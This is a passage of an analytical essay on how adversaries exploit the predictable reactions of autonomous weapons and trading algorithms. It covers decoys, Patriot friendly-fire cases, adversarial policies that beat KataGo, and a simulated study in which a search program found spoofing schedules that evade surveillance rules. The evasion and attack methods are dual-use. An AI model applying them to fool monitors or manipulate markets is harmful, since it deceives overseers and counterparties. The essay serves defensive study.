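That was a fair description of software in 1983, but it is less obviously true of systems that can reason about unfamiliar situations. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre for 80,000 Hours, suggested that a modern language model might have doubted the alarm for the same reasons Petrov did. "They might, maybe," Scharre answered, but he questioned how reliably they would. Developers have no examples of a surprise nuclear attack to train or test a model on, so they could not measure how often it would be right. He preferred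 to give AI a narrower job, such as listing reasons an alarm might be false.

The incident is also weaker evidence about human judgement than it first appears. Petrov later put the odds that the attack was real at about even, so another officer might well have reported it. Nobody knows how his superiors would have responded. Above all, no one was trying to deceive him. His belief that a real attack would be massive was also a rule, and an enemy who knew that Soviet officers followed it could have faked a large attack. The call to the radar crews was a better safeguard, because a deceiver would have had to fool two separate sets of instruments.

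People also tend to trust machines too much, a habit known as automation bias. Brown, Gould and Hamilton imagine a commander whose AI system warns that Russian tanks are crossing a border and proposes several responses. With minutes to act and no time to check, the commander may simply approve one. Human oversight would then delay escalation without preventing it. Experts convened by the research organisation RAND also worried that commanders might launch strikes on the advice of AI assistants that someone had fed false information, according to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018).

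In such cases the enemy deceives the person by deceiving the machine. Scharre has moved towards this view. In his March 2026 CNAS article he warned that enemies could mislead military AI without access to it, by leaving false data in the environment "like cognitive land mines". The following month, in Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), he reported that US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in the war on Iran, with AI tools helping to set priorities and plan strikes. A person can approve every target and still depend on the machine for most of what they know about those targets.

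Bad information can also come from one's own side. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called VRYAN to estimate the likelihood of a surprise American attack from signs such as the size of blood stocks. According to Scharre, the KGB judged its agents by how much they reported, so the agents filled the system with worthless data.

Scharre's 2016 study also makes a more modest and defensible claim for human control, that a person may not prevent the first mistake but can stop the weapon from repeating it. That would help against an enemy who wanted to empty a ship's magazine or turn a hundred weapons on their owners. It would help much less against one who needed only a single shot to start a crisis. In 1988, although no enemy had set out to trick them, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter, and their single decision to shoot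 it down killed all 290 people on board.

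## Evidence from weapons, exercises and game-playing systems

A behavioural hack of an autonomous weapon needs an enemy who sets out to provoke a reaction, a machine whose own rule produces that reaction, and a weapon that acts without waiting for a person. The public record contains no confirmed case with all three, but several cases have some of them.

| Evidence | Did anyone intend it? | Who or what judged wrongly | Who or what chose the action |
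|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli decoys, 1982 | Yes | Missile crews | The crews |
| Russian decoy drones, since 2024 | Yes | Radars and the people using them | Largely people |
| Patriot shootdowns, 2003 | No | Software and operators | Operators |
| US Marines' exercise | Yes, as a test | Detection software | No decision to fire |
| Adversarial policies | Yes, in simulation | A program built with machine learning | The program, in a game |

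### Decoys in combat

On 9 June 1982 Israel attacked 19 Syrian missile batteries in and around Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. These batteries use radar to find and follow aircraft, but an anti-radiation missile can follow the radar's signal back to its source. A crew can make its battery harder to hit by leaving the radar off, but it can hardly fight without it.

Israel first sent in remotely piloted drones to get the Syrians to switch on their radars, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bekaa Valley War* (2002), which draws on an interview with David Ivry, who commanded the Israeli air force during the war. Fighters then fired anti-radiation missiles at the radars. Within two hours, Israel had destroyed all 19 batteries without losing an aircraft.

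The operation had all four steps of a behavioural hack. Before the war, Israeli drones had tested the batteries' radar and radio frequencies, and aircrews had practised for months against dummy sites in the Negev desert. Israel knew how both the crews and their equipment worked. On the day, the Syrians made themselves more predictable by ordering their own fighters to land. Ivry believed this was meant to let the crews shoot at anything in the air. Israel used drones to trigger the reaction and missiles to exploit it militarily.

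But the predictable reaction came from people following their training and orders. It is also unclear how much the decoys contributed. Israel had already located every battery by drone, and it jammed Syrian communications and tracked the battle with airborne radar. Clary, a US Air Force major who wrote a case study of the operation, ranked it among the most lopsided in modern warfare. Ivry attributed the absence of losses mainly to luck. His account also comes from the attacking side, which could see that the radars came on but not what each crew was thinking.

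Russia has used decoys on a far larger scale since 2024, mixing them into mass attacks on Ukraine by Shaheds, long-range drones that explode on impact. One decoy, the Parodiya, is made of plywood and carries a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar waves strongly back towards their source and makes the decoy look like a Shahed on radar. Ukrainian News' *Russian armed forces launch about 50% of false targets for air defense* reports that decoys could make up half of a mass launch and were meant to draw fire and open a corridor for the armed drones.

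Russia launched 5,131 drones in December 2025, of which 3,065 were strike drones and the rest decoys, according to calculations in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026). Decoys therefore made up 40% of the total, while the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, put their share at 38%.

Decoys can be used on this scale because they cost far less than armed drones. A Gerbera, the most common type of decoy, costs $2,000 to $3,000 and a Shahed $50,000 to $70,000, according to Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month*. At the middle of those ranges, December's 2,066 decoys cost about as much as 86 Shaheds. Ukraine failed to intercept 987 drones that month. Some of those were presumably decoys, so the number of armed drones that the decoys helped to get through can't be worked out from this figure.

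A radar that detects a Parodiya measures the echo correctly, but the echo suggests a more dangerous aircraft. Like a spoof order, the decoy is a genuine but misleading input. People still do much of the shooting. *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* (Romanenko, 2026) cites an air force statement that, by the end of winter, crews operating interceptor drones accounted for about 30% of the aerial targets Ukraine destroyed. The published totals don't separate decoys that misled an automatic classifier from those that misled a person.

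The crews may not have been misled. They know about two in five of the drones are decoys, but some Gerberas carry warheads, and others scout for air-defence positions and record where the armed drones hit, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russian Gerbera drones take new role*. Ignoring possible decoys would therefore be reckless. The crews are much like the market maker who knows some cancelled orders are spoofs but can't tell which. Russia can exploit their reaction even though they know it is using decoys and are right to fire.

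### Two Patriot shootdowns

The best-documented case of a weapon's classification rule leading to the death of the wrong people involved the US Patriot missile system in 2003, although no enemy had tricked it. On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew fired, killing both airmen.

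The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains how this happened. The software identified missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an electronic challenge called IFF, for "identification friend or foe". Its criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's IFF almost certainly had a fault, probably a failed power supply that triggered no cockpit warning.

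Two IFF codes might have saved the aircraft. The battery could send the encrypted challenge but received no answer. It had never loaded the simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and had little information about the surrounding airspace.

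The crew had about a minute to decide. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, three minutes passed between the classification and the aircraft's destruction. The British inquiry concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. But the army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had followed the rules of engagement and fired in "perceived self-defense".

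Human approval failed here even though no one disobeyed an instruction. An enemy who knew the criteria would have had trouble making a friendly aircraft lose its IFF and fly the right path. Matching the flight profile with an unmanned aircraft might have been easier, and could at least have wasted missiles. Broad criteria can be triggered by more kinds of object, which endangered the Tornado and also helps such an enemy. The narrower criteria that the inquiry wanted could miss an unfamiliar missile.

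Eleven days later, Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, near Karbala in central Iraq. One battery mistook his aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which also labelled the aircraft's track as a missile's. Seconds later, another battery made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was aimed at it. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes the official summary's finding that the matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident". The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

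The radar crews Stanislav Petrov consulted used a different system from his, but the second battery used the same type of system as the first, and each mistaken report seemed to confirm the other. An enemy who found an input that misled one battery might therefore be able to mislead another with it, and an operator would be less likely to object when the two agreed.

Patriot batteries had already fired at false targets in the 1991 Gulf War, launching 22 missiles by one count and 24 by another, according to the US Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*. The department found no such firings after 23 January, within a week of the war's start, and presumed that changes to equipment and software had solved the problem. An enemy who had discovered the same fault would have had only a few days to exploit it.

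### The Marines who hid from a detector

Scharre describes a more deliberate test in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). DARPA was developing a system to recognise people approaching a squad of soldiers in a city. For six days a squad of Marines walked around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh they tried to touch the robot without being detected.

All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two approached under a cardboard box, and one stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him. The software had learned to recognise people walking, and none of them looked enough like a person walking. Scharre calls this problem distributional shift, meaning that the system's input is unlike its training data.

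The story comes from Phil Root, the deputy director of DARPA's Defense Sciences Office, who told it to Scharre. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* repeats it from the book and adds an interview with Scharre, so it is not an independent account of the test. Root's version doesn't include how often the system detected Marines who walked normally that day, or how many false alarms it raised. Without those figures, the result could reflect either a good detector with a blind spot or a poor detector.

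It is still one of the few military examples in which people deliberately exploited what a machine had learned. They had a good idea of what that was because they had spent six days supplying its training data. They only stopped it from reacting, though, which is easier than making it attack a chosen target. Root recalled that "You could hear them giggling the whole time," and for that reason alone a person on guard would probably have done better.

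Scharre told Task & Purpose that the test did not reflect what AI could do even in 2023. A newer detector might easily recognise a somersaulting Marine. His more lasting point was that soldiers face opponents who keep inventing things outside the training data.

### Opponents that win by lying down

An adversarial policy is a way of acting, found by training against a fixed opponent, that makes that opponent fail. The attacker changes only its own behaviour, whereas many adversarial examples use altered images or prices. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) compares this with a trading case that is close to the definition of behavioural hacking, in which an attacker can send orders that appear in a rival's market data but can't alter anyone else's orders.

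Researchers tested the idea on simulated robots playing two-player games. The victim programs had learned by self-play, practising against earlier versions of their opponents, and could beat a range of ordinary players. The attacker could observe a victim's actions without limit but couldn't see the victim's code or numerical weights.

Suppose the game is in state s, the attacker takes action a and the victim takes action v. The next state s′ depends on all three:

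s′ ~ T(s, a, v), where v ~ π(s)

Here T stands for the rules and physics of the game, π for the victim's policy, and ~ means "drawn at random from". Because π never changes, the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment and learn by trial and error which actions lead to a win. Gleave and colleagues consider a fixed victim realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then freeze it so that retraining can't introduce new faults. Freezing the model would also let an enemy train against a policy that doesn't change.

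In a game called You Shall Not Pass, a runner has to get past a blocker to a finish line. The blocker, which was the trained attacker, never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner usually fell over without being touched. To find out why, the researchers repeated the test with a runner that could not see the blocker's movements.

| Blocker | Wins when the runner can see it | Wins when the runner cannot |
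|---|---|---|
| Ordinary opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Trained attacker | 86% | 1% |

Blinding the runner made it do worse against an ordinary blocker but almost completely protected it from the attacker. The attacker was therefore winning because of what the runner saw. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games, so odd behaviour alone was not enough.

The attack took about eight hours of training on four processor cores and used less than 3% as many practice steps as the victim's own training. In simulated sumo wrestling, where falling over loses the match, the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. It beat one victim 88% of the time, but beat two others only 62% and 45% of the time, less often than ordinary opponents did. It did worse still when both wrestlers had simpler, four-legged bodies, perhaps because it then controlled fewer of the numbers the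 victim received.

Retraining the runner against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But the runner could then no longer handle an ordinary blocker unless it was trained against both opponents, and even then it did worse than before. When Gleave and colleagues trained a new attacker against the retrained runner, the new attacker won at least as often as the first had. It also lay down, but it won by tripping the runner, so the retraining had at least forced the attacker to make contact.

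### The attack on KataGo

These simulated robots were not very skilled, so a stronger victim might have been harder to fool. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Players take turns placing stones and capture a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo plays far better than any human, and enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019 without reporting this kind of weakness.

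The attacker could enter any position into a copy of KataGo's neural network and get its output, but it had no access to the weights. It trained against that copy, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones. When it planned ahead, it used the copy to predict KataGo's replies.

The first successful attack tricked KataGo into passing its turn too early, so the game ended while the attacker was ahead on a technicality of the scoring rules for computer Go. The attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead search. Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing when doing so could still affect the result, and the attack lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

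Another attacker, trained against the repaired program, found a more serious flaw. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo when KataGo examined about 4,096 positions before each move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans. With ten million positions, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

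The attacking program played Go so badly that human amateurs beat it, yet it beat KataGo, a program that beats professionals. Training it took a lot of computing power, about 14% as much as training KataGo, but much of that went into finding the trick for the first time. A Go expert on the research team learned the trick from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start.

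The trained attacker did much worse against Go programs it had not practised on, winning 6.1% of games against one and 3.5% against another. People who understood the trick adapted it better and beat several other leading programs. An enemy who tested one model of a weapon might learn something useful about another, particularly if they understood why an attack on the first model worked.

### What happened when KataGo's defenders responded

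KataGo's developers began to include ring positions in its training in December 2022, and the original attacker could soon hardly win a game. But a modified attacker, after further training, won 47% of games against an updated KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly, training new attackers against each. The defences were versions of KataGo with more of this training, a copy of KataGo that they put through nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve, and a new program they built around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network. In the table, "search" is roughly the number of positions the victim examined before each move.

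| Defence | Victim's search | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attacks in the table exploited some version of the ring. Another attack used a different flaw, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing. That attack won 91% of games at a low level of search, but extra search was a better defence against it than against the ring.

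Each defence helped by increasing the computing power needed for an attack. After nine rounds, the defender lost only a few per cent of its games to attacks it had already met. A new attacker beat that defender in 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it examined 4,096. The attacker from the ninth round, after further training, still won 42% of games at the highest setting. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks used 18 times as much computing power as training the defender against them.

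KataGo's developer offered an explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the research. Rings rarely form when the program plays itself, so it gets little training on them, and what it learns from ordinary groups of stones doesn't carry over well. Rings can also differ in size, in what lies inside them and in how many escape routes they have, so the number of possible rings is vast, and an attacker needs to find only one that KataGo misjudges.

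More recent programs may be harder to beat. Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined two kinds of network and reduced the ring attack's measured success rate from 70% to 24%. However, they used only 24 recorded games, and KataGo's earlier defences had also worked until somebody trained a new attacker. Contributors to KataGo released stronger networks in March and April 2026, but all the published win rates are for older networks.

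A program should be relatively easy to defend in Go, because the board is small, the rules are exact, and an opponent can only place a stone or pass. A weapon's sensors take in far more, and an enemy has more ways to influence the weapon. But the attacker in Go could practise in private for as long as needed, against an exact copy of the program, and count every win. To practise in a similar way, an enemy would need a captured or purchased weapon, or a very good simulation of one.

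### Tests on simulated drones and armies

Recent research has moved closer to military settings, but mostly in simulation. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes tests in StarCraft II, a video game about commanding armies. The attacker controls neutral participants in the victims' surroundings and trains them to make the victims fail. A third party could similarly provoke one side's patrols on a tense border.

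The researchers also tried to retrain victims against three such attackers on one map. The training never settled on a stable policy, and it significantly affected the victims' performance when nobody was attacking. An existing defence called PATROL worked when one attacker faced one victim with directly opposed goals and the defender knew something about the attack in advance, but few battles are that simple.

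*StarCraft* units receive clean information about a made-up world, so these results come from conditions very different from those a weapon with real sensors would face. Drone studies use more realistic tasks but often give the attacker other powers. *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025) simulates a drone avoiding obstacles while an attacker makes small, calculated changes to its inputs, which is a false-data attack. The attacker needs to know the drone's policy to calculate these changes, and the proposed method is to infer it from ADS-B, the unencrypted signals with which aircraft broadcast their position and speed.

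That proposal is the only part of the attack relevant to behavioural hacking. An enemy who could learn how a drone reacts by listening to its broadcasts would not have to lose any aircraft probing it. But a military drone on a combat mission has good reason not to broadcast its position, so the method is a greater threat to civilian drones or to military drones in training.

*ASGARD* (2026) deals with attacks on the commands that a drone's controller issues. Altering those commands requires access to the drone's systems, so this is ordinary hacking. The study also describes earlier work in which retraining a controller made a learned attack less successful but did not stop it entirely, much as happened with Go-playing systems.

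### What secrecy does to the evidence

There is no confirmed public case of an enemy exploiting an autonomous weapon's learned or programmed reactions to make it attack the wrong target or hold its fire. Confirming one would require records of what the weapon detected and did, an explanation of the rule it followed, and proof that the enemy triggered that reaction deliberately. Michael Coscia's trial could bring together his software, his trading records and his programmer's testimony. In war, the evidence would be split between the two sides, since one holds the weapon's records and the other knows whether it planned the trick.

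A weapon's owner and an attacker who has manipulated the weapon both have reasons to keep the attack secret. Disclosing it would let the owner's other enemies know about the weakness, and would also prompt the owner to fix it. If the attacker says nothing, the owner may never find out that anyone caused the failure. A weapon lured into hitting a friendly aircraft could look much like the friendly-fire accidents of 2003.

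Details of even those accidents took a long time to become public, although no enemy was involved and a dead pilot's family was waiting for answers. In February 2004, while the army was keeping both of its investigations secret, Riggs (2004) asked in *Blue On Blue* whether chronic faults in the newly upgraded Patriot had contributed to White's death. Central Command did not release its summary of the F/A-18 investigation until December, more than 20 months after the shootdown, and the summary still didn't explain how the operators had mistaken an aircraft for a much faster missile. The British report on the Tornado is far more informative, but it describes an accident between allies whose investigators shared their evidence.

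A calculation with invented numbers shows how much secrecy matters. Suppose someone initially puts the chance that such an attack has happened at 50%. Finding no public report of one should lower that estimate to about 17% if four out of five attacks would become public, but only to about 44% if one in five would.

Secrecy therefore makes the lack of known cases weak evidence that autonomous weapons are safe from this technique, but it isn't evidence that such cases exist. The lack may also have a simpler explanation. Few fully autonomous weapons have been in use for long, and where a person still approves each shot, an enemy has had less reason to study the machine alone.

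## Defences and how they have performed

A defender can interrupt a behavioural hack by keeping the attacker from learning the rule, weakening the trigger, or taking away the gain. If these fail, the defender can still limit the damage. Trading firms, exchanges and regulators have tried or simulated all four approaches, so far more evidence about them comes from markets than from war.

### Hiding or varying the rule

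Trading firms guard their code closely, but secrecy offers little protection if outsiders can watch the program react. Larsen and Veiby exploited Timber Hill's algorithm without ever seeing its code. Michael Coscia needed to know only a rule that many firms shared, and the fake orders that Goldblum and colleagues designed for one kind of neural network also worked on another.

Making a program's reactions random slows an attacker's probing but does not stop it. If a program reacts to a lopsided order book only half the time, a trader who probes ten times has less than one chance in a thousand of seeing no reaction. Randomness has a larger effect on the attacker's profit. In the earlier example of a 300-lot fake order, halving the average reaction cuts the spoofer's saving from 6 tick-lots to 3, and the highest chance of a fill the spoofer can tolerate from 1% to 0.5%. But the program also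 ignores half of the genuine warnings in the book.

Randomness also does not fix a bad rule. If Timber Hill's program had moved its prices by a random amount that averaged 0.10 kroner regardless of trade size, the same trades would have earned the same profit on average. A price step that grew with the size of the trade would have removed the profit, even if the firm had published the formula.

Random behaviour also takes more runs to test. If a program always does the same thing in a given situation, one test of that situation is enough. If it chooses at random, a tester who wants to be 95% confident that it does something harmful less than once in 1,000 times needs about 3,000 runs with no harmful result. The owner will also struggle to tell a fault from an unlucky draw, or to explain a loss to a client.

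### Weakening the trigger

A trading program can ignore orders that are very new or far from the best price. Coscia's large orders lasted less than a second, so a program that ignored every order younger than a second would have been immune to them. Navinder Sarao's orders stayed in the book for minutes, but they were several ticks from the best price, and a program that used only the nearest prices would have ignored them. During the long session on 6 May 2010, his program also changed each order every two or three seconds on average. A filter that measured an order's age from its last change would have discounted many of them.

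Honest market makers also change their quotes constantly, so the filter discards much of the real information along with the fake. A spoofer who learns about the filter can wait a little longer before cancelling, though this increases the risk that somebody accepts the order.

An exchange can instead hide part of the order book from everyone. *A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman, 2018) simulates an exchange that conceals a fixed number of the best price levels on each side. A fake order has to be visible to mislead anyone, so the spoofer must place it behind the hidden levels, where it has less influence. Spoofers could probe for the hidden prices, but the effort and risk outweighed what they gained. Honest traders lose information too, and hiding prices left them better off in only some of the simulated markets.

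A third option is to limit how much any one account can display. The most thorough test of such limits is *TradeGauntlet*, a simulated market that Nandi and colleagues built to measure what controls on automated traders prevent, what they miss and how much they burden honest users.

The value of a limit depends on how strongly prices follow the order book, so the researchers first measured that link for five Nasdaq stocks on 21 June 2012. The table shows how far the mid-price moved over the next second, as a fraction of half the spread, for each unit of imbalance across the three best prices.

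| Stock | Price move per unit of imbalance | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.018 | −0.003 to 0.039 |
| Amazon | 0.032 | 0.015 to 0.049 |
| Google | 0.016 | −0.005 to 0.037 |
| Intel | 0.348 | 0.287 to 0.417 |
| Microsoft | 0.479 | 0.406 to 0.574 |

The two groups look very different mainly because the price moves are measured in spreads. Apple, Amazon and Google had spreads of several ticks, while Intel and Microsoft usually had a spread of one. Measured in ticks, all five prices moved by 0.13 to 0.24 per unit of imbalance. At 0.24, the 300-lot fake order from the earlier example would save its owner only 1.4 tick-lots within a second, and would lose money on average if its chance of being filled exceeded about 0.24%. Over ten seconds, the response for Intel and Microsoft grew to about a full tick, so waiting is worthwhile if the fake order survives that long.

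These correlations come from a single day and do not show what one trader's fake orders would do. To check, the researchers placed fake orders in ABIDES, a separate simulated market where 1,116 programmed traders together set the price. Small orders one tick behind the best price moved it about as much as the Intel and Microsoft figures predicted. But six times the volume had no greater effect after one second, and orders five ticks back hardly moved the price in that time. Part of the effect near the best price may have come from other traders trading against the fake orders, rather than from programs reading the order book.

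### Limits on one order and limits on the total

In *TradeGauntlet*'s market, 10 lots normally wait at each of three prices on each side. One control rejects any single order of more than 20 lots, but it accepts six orders for 10 lots at the same price, which add as much to the order book as one order for 60. A second control prevents this by capping the account's total waiting orders at 20 lots on each side.

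The total cap weakens the false signal by less than it cuts the fake orders. With 30 honest lots on each side, 60 fake ones create an imbalance of 60/120, or 0.5, and 20 create one of 20/80, or 0.25. Cutting the fake orders by two-thirds therefore only halves the imbalance. In the simulation, the cap also cut the gains of a script that split its fake orders by a little under half, from 4.32 to 2.30 tick-lots a session when prices responded as Intel's did, and from 5.86 to 3.04 when they responded as Microsoft's did.

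Nandi and colleagues then used a search program to look for better schedules of fake orders. Comparing the best schedules found with and without a cap, they estimated that the 20-lot cap removed roughly 40% of the gain and a 10-lot cap roughly 60 to 67%. These estimates are approximate because they compare results from different searches. When only orders within three ticks of the best price could move the market, which the ABIDES test suggests is more realistic, the 20-lot cap removed at most a quarter of the gain, and none for Microsoft.

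"Gain" here means how much better off a schedule was because prices responded to the order book. The schedules lost money, typically between 16 and 25 tick-lots a session, because they paid the spread on their genuine trades. Spoofing reduced that loss but did not turn it into a profit.

The tighter limit, a 10-lot cap, hurt honest traders. A program buying on a schedule completed 20 percentage points less of its order, and large market makers could hardly trade. The 20-lot cap had little effect on most honest programs, although one slow-moving market maker lost 31% of its volume. The large market maker lost about 9% under a separate rule that temporarily blocked accounts with very high cancellation rates.

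### Taking away the gain

The US ban on spoofing, part of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, is meant to deter people from placing fake orders, but it does not stop algorithms reacting to them. The ban was slow to work. Coscia started his programs in August 2011, within weeks of it taking effect, and Sarao kept spoofing for years. In 2020 JPMorgan, where Gregg Smith and Michael Nowak had worked, agreed to pay $920 million over spoofing that had continued well after the ban.

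Penalties deter only if traders expect to be caught. On the terms of Sarao's settlement, somebody who spoofs for a gain of G keeps it if nobody notices and loses 2G overall if the authorities succeed. With a probability p of being caught, the average result is

(1 − p)G − 2pG = G(1 − 3p)

which is positive whenever p is below one in three. The threat of prison lowers that threshold, though Sarao's sentence of home detention lowered it less than prosecutors might once have hoped. The exchange had noticed his orders in March 2010, five years before his arrest, so the weak point was less the monitoring than what anyone did about it.

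The need to prove intent further weakens the ban as a deterrent, and the ban does not cover an attacker who makes real purchases and sales, as the two Norwegians did.

Another problem with surveillance software is that a spoofer can learn its rules. The rules in *TradeGauntlet* raised an alert when an account traded on one side of the book while it had suspicious orders on the other. Orders counted as suspicious if there was a single large order within three ticks of the best price, several orders that added up to a large one, or orders at three or more different prices. The rules also flagged any account that traded with itself.

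The search program found ways around all of the rules. In the test with the strongest price response, it posted a 40-lot order one tick behind the best price, cancelled it, posted another order five ticks behind, and then made its genuine trade while its one remaining fake order was outside the three-tick zone. This gained 81% as much as the six-order script, which had raised an alert every time. The researchers ran 24 such searches and tested each winning schedule on 100 new simulated sessions, and the rules flagged none of the 2,400 sessions.

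Real price movements made the schedules harder to hide. When Nandi and colleagues replayed them against Nasdaq prices from 2012 with no limits on orders, the rules flagged them in 16 to 23 of 30 periods, because price jumps brought the fake orders too close to the market price. A new search trained on those prices reduced the alerts to three or four. In the setting with the strongest price response, avoiding alerts reduced the gain by about 70%.

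Two other detectors did better on the 2,400 sessions. One counted how many messages an account sent to the exchange per trade. The other was a statistical model trained on examples, which weighed seven features, such as how much of the displayed volume the account cancelled.

| Detector | Spoofing sessions flagged, of 2,400 | Large market maker's honest sessions flagged, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 0 | 0 |
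| Messages per trade | 1,816 | 22 |
| Trained model | 2,400 | 15 |
| Any of the three | 2,400 | 23 |

The perfect score overstates how well the trained model detects spoofing. The model had learned from random schedules of the same general type as those in the test, and it relied most on one difference between the two groups, which was that every spoofing schedule made its genuine trades with market orders while the honest programs waited for others to trade with them. It was never tested on a spoofer who also waited, and who might therefore avoid detection.

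With a 15% false-alarm rate, most of the sessions the detector flags would be innocent if spoofing is rare. If one session in 1,000 by traders like that market maker involved spoofing, the detector would flag it and about 150 innocent ones. An exchange could use such a detector to choose which accounts to investigate, but it would be a poor basis for automatic punishment.

A lack of alerts does not mean that a control works. The rule against combined orders could never raise an alert, because it needed three times the normal volume to do so and the total cap stopped an account from displaying more than twice the normal volume.

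The researchers also gave honest trading tasks to two Anthropic language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, in 1,680 sessions. The only alerts came from the models accidentally trading with themselves. The alerts disappeared when the controls blocked such trades, but Sonnet's matched buying and selling also fell by about 15%. A one-sentence reminder about conduct cut Sonnet's alerts from 10 in 30 sessions to 2. Sonnet refused in all 240 rounds when asked to design evasive spoofing schedules. This is reassuring about one model and one prompt, but it offers no protection against a simple search program.

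### Limiting the damage

Circuit breakers halt trading after a sharp price move, to stop a cascade, whoever or whatever started it. They can't prevent ordinary spoofing, because a typical session of Sarao's moved the E-mini by about one tick, which is too little for any exchange to halt trading.

The five-second halt in the E-mini on 6 May 2010 is the best-known success, but a single case can't show that the halt caused the recovery. The halt also covered only the futures, and many individual shares kept falling after the futures had started to recover.

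US regulators then introduced pauses for individual shares and tightened the rules for halting the whole market. The market-wide halt was triggered four times in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. An industry working group concluded that the halts had calmed trading, though its members had an interest in a system they helped to run. The pauses for individual securities had worked less well on 24 August 2015, when exchanges imposed nearly 1,300 of them. Many were in funds whose prices depend on other shares, and the pauses made it harder for arbitrageurs to bring prices back into line.

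China's experience with trading halts was worse. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Because the limits were known in advance, investors who feared being locked in had a reason to sell before the market reached them. The market closed early on two of the rule's first four days, and the authorities then suspended the rule.

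Other safeguards operate within the trading firm. A US rule adopted in November 2010 requires brokers to check orders against risk limits before sending them to an exchange. It was in force during Knight Capital's accident in 2012, and the Securities and Exchange Commission later fined the firm for breaking it. Limits can also be too loose. In 2022 a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion and passed the rest to an execution algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled. A hard limit on order size would have blocked the entire order.

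Automatic shut-offs protect the firm that uses them but can hurt everyone else. According to the regulators' final report on the flash crash, many firms' systems paused automatically when prices fell too fast. Each pause was prudent, but together they removed buyers when they were needed. An attacker who knew what triggered a rival's shut-off could push that rival out of the market without fooling its trading rule.

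### What carries over to weapons

The only financial defence without a military equivalent is the law against deceiving trading algorithms, since the laws of war allow most deception. Armed forces therefore have to rely more on limiting what a deceived weapon can do.

Limits on area, time and the number of engagements resemble a broker's risk limits. If the imaginary ship's gun may fire only ten times before a person renews its permission, a trick can trigger at most ten shots. But the enemy can then send ten decoys and leave the ship undefended until somebody renews the permission. The limit is still worth having if the greater danger is shooting down friendly aircraft, but less so if missiles are attacking the ship.

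The distinction *TradeGauntlet* draws between a single order and the total also matters for drones. A hundred drones limited to two engagements each can still make 200 mistakes. A limit on the whole fleet would stop them sooner, but the drones would have to communicate to keep count, and an enemy can jam their communications.

Human approval helps most when the person has another source of information, as Stanislav Petrov did when he called the radar crews. The number of targets people can review is also limited. If a crew needs 20 seconds to judge each target and 30 drones arrive within two minutes, the crew can examine only six, so decoys can use up its attention as well as its ammunition.

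Adversarial testing, in which the developer hires people or trains programs to defeat the weapon, has the strongest experimental support. Nine rounds of attack and defence made the Go program KataGo much harder to beat, but it remained vulnerable. Making a weapon harder to defeat may be enough if the enemy has few chances to practise.

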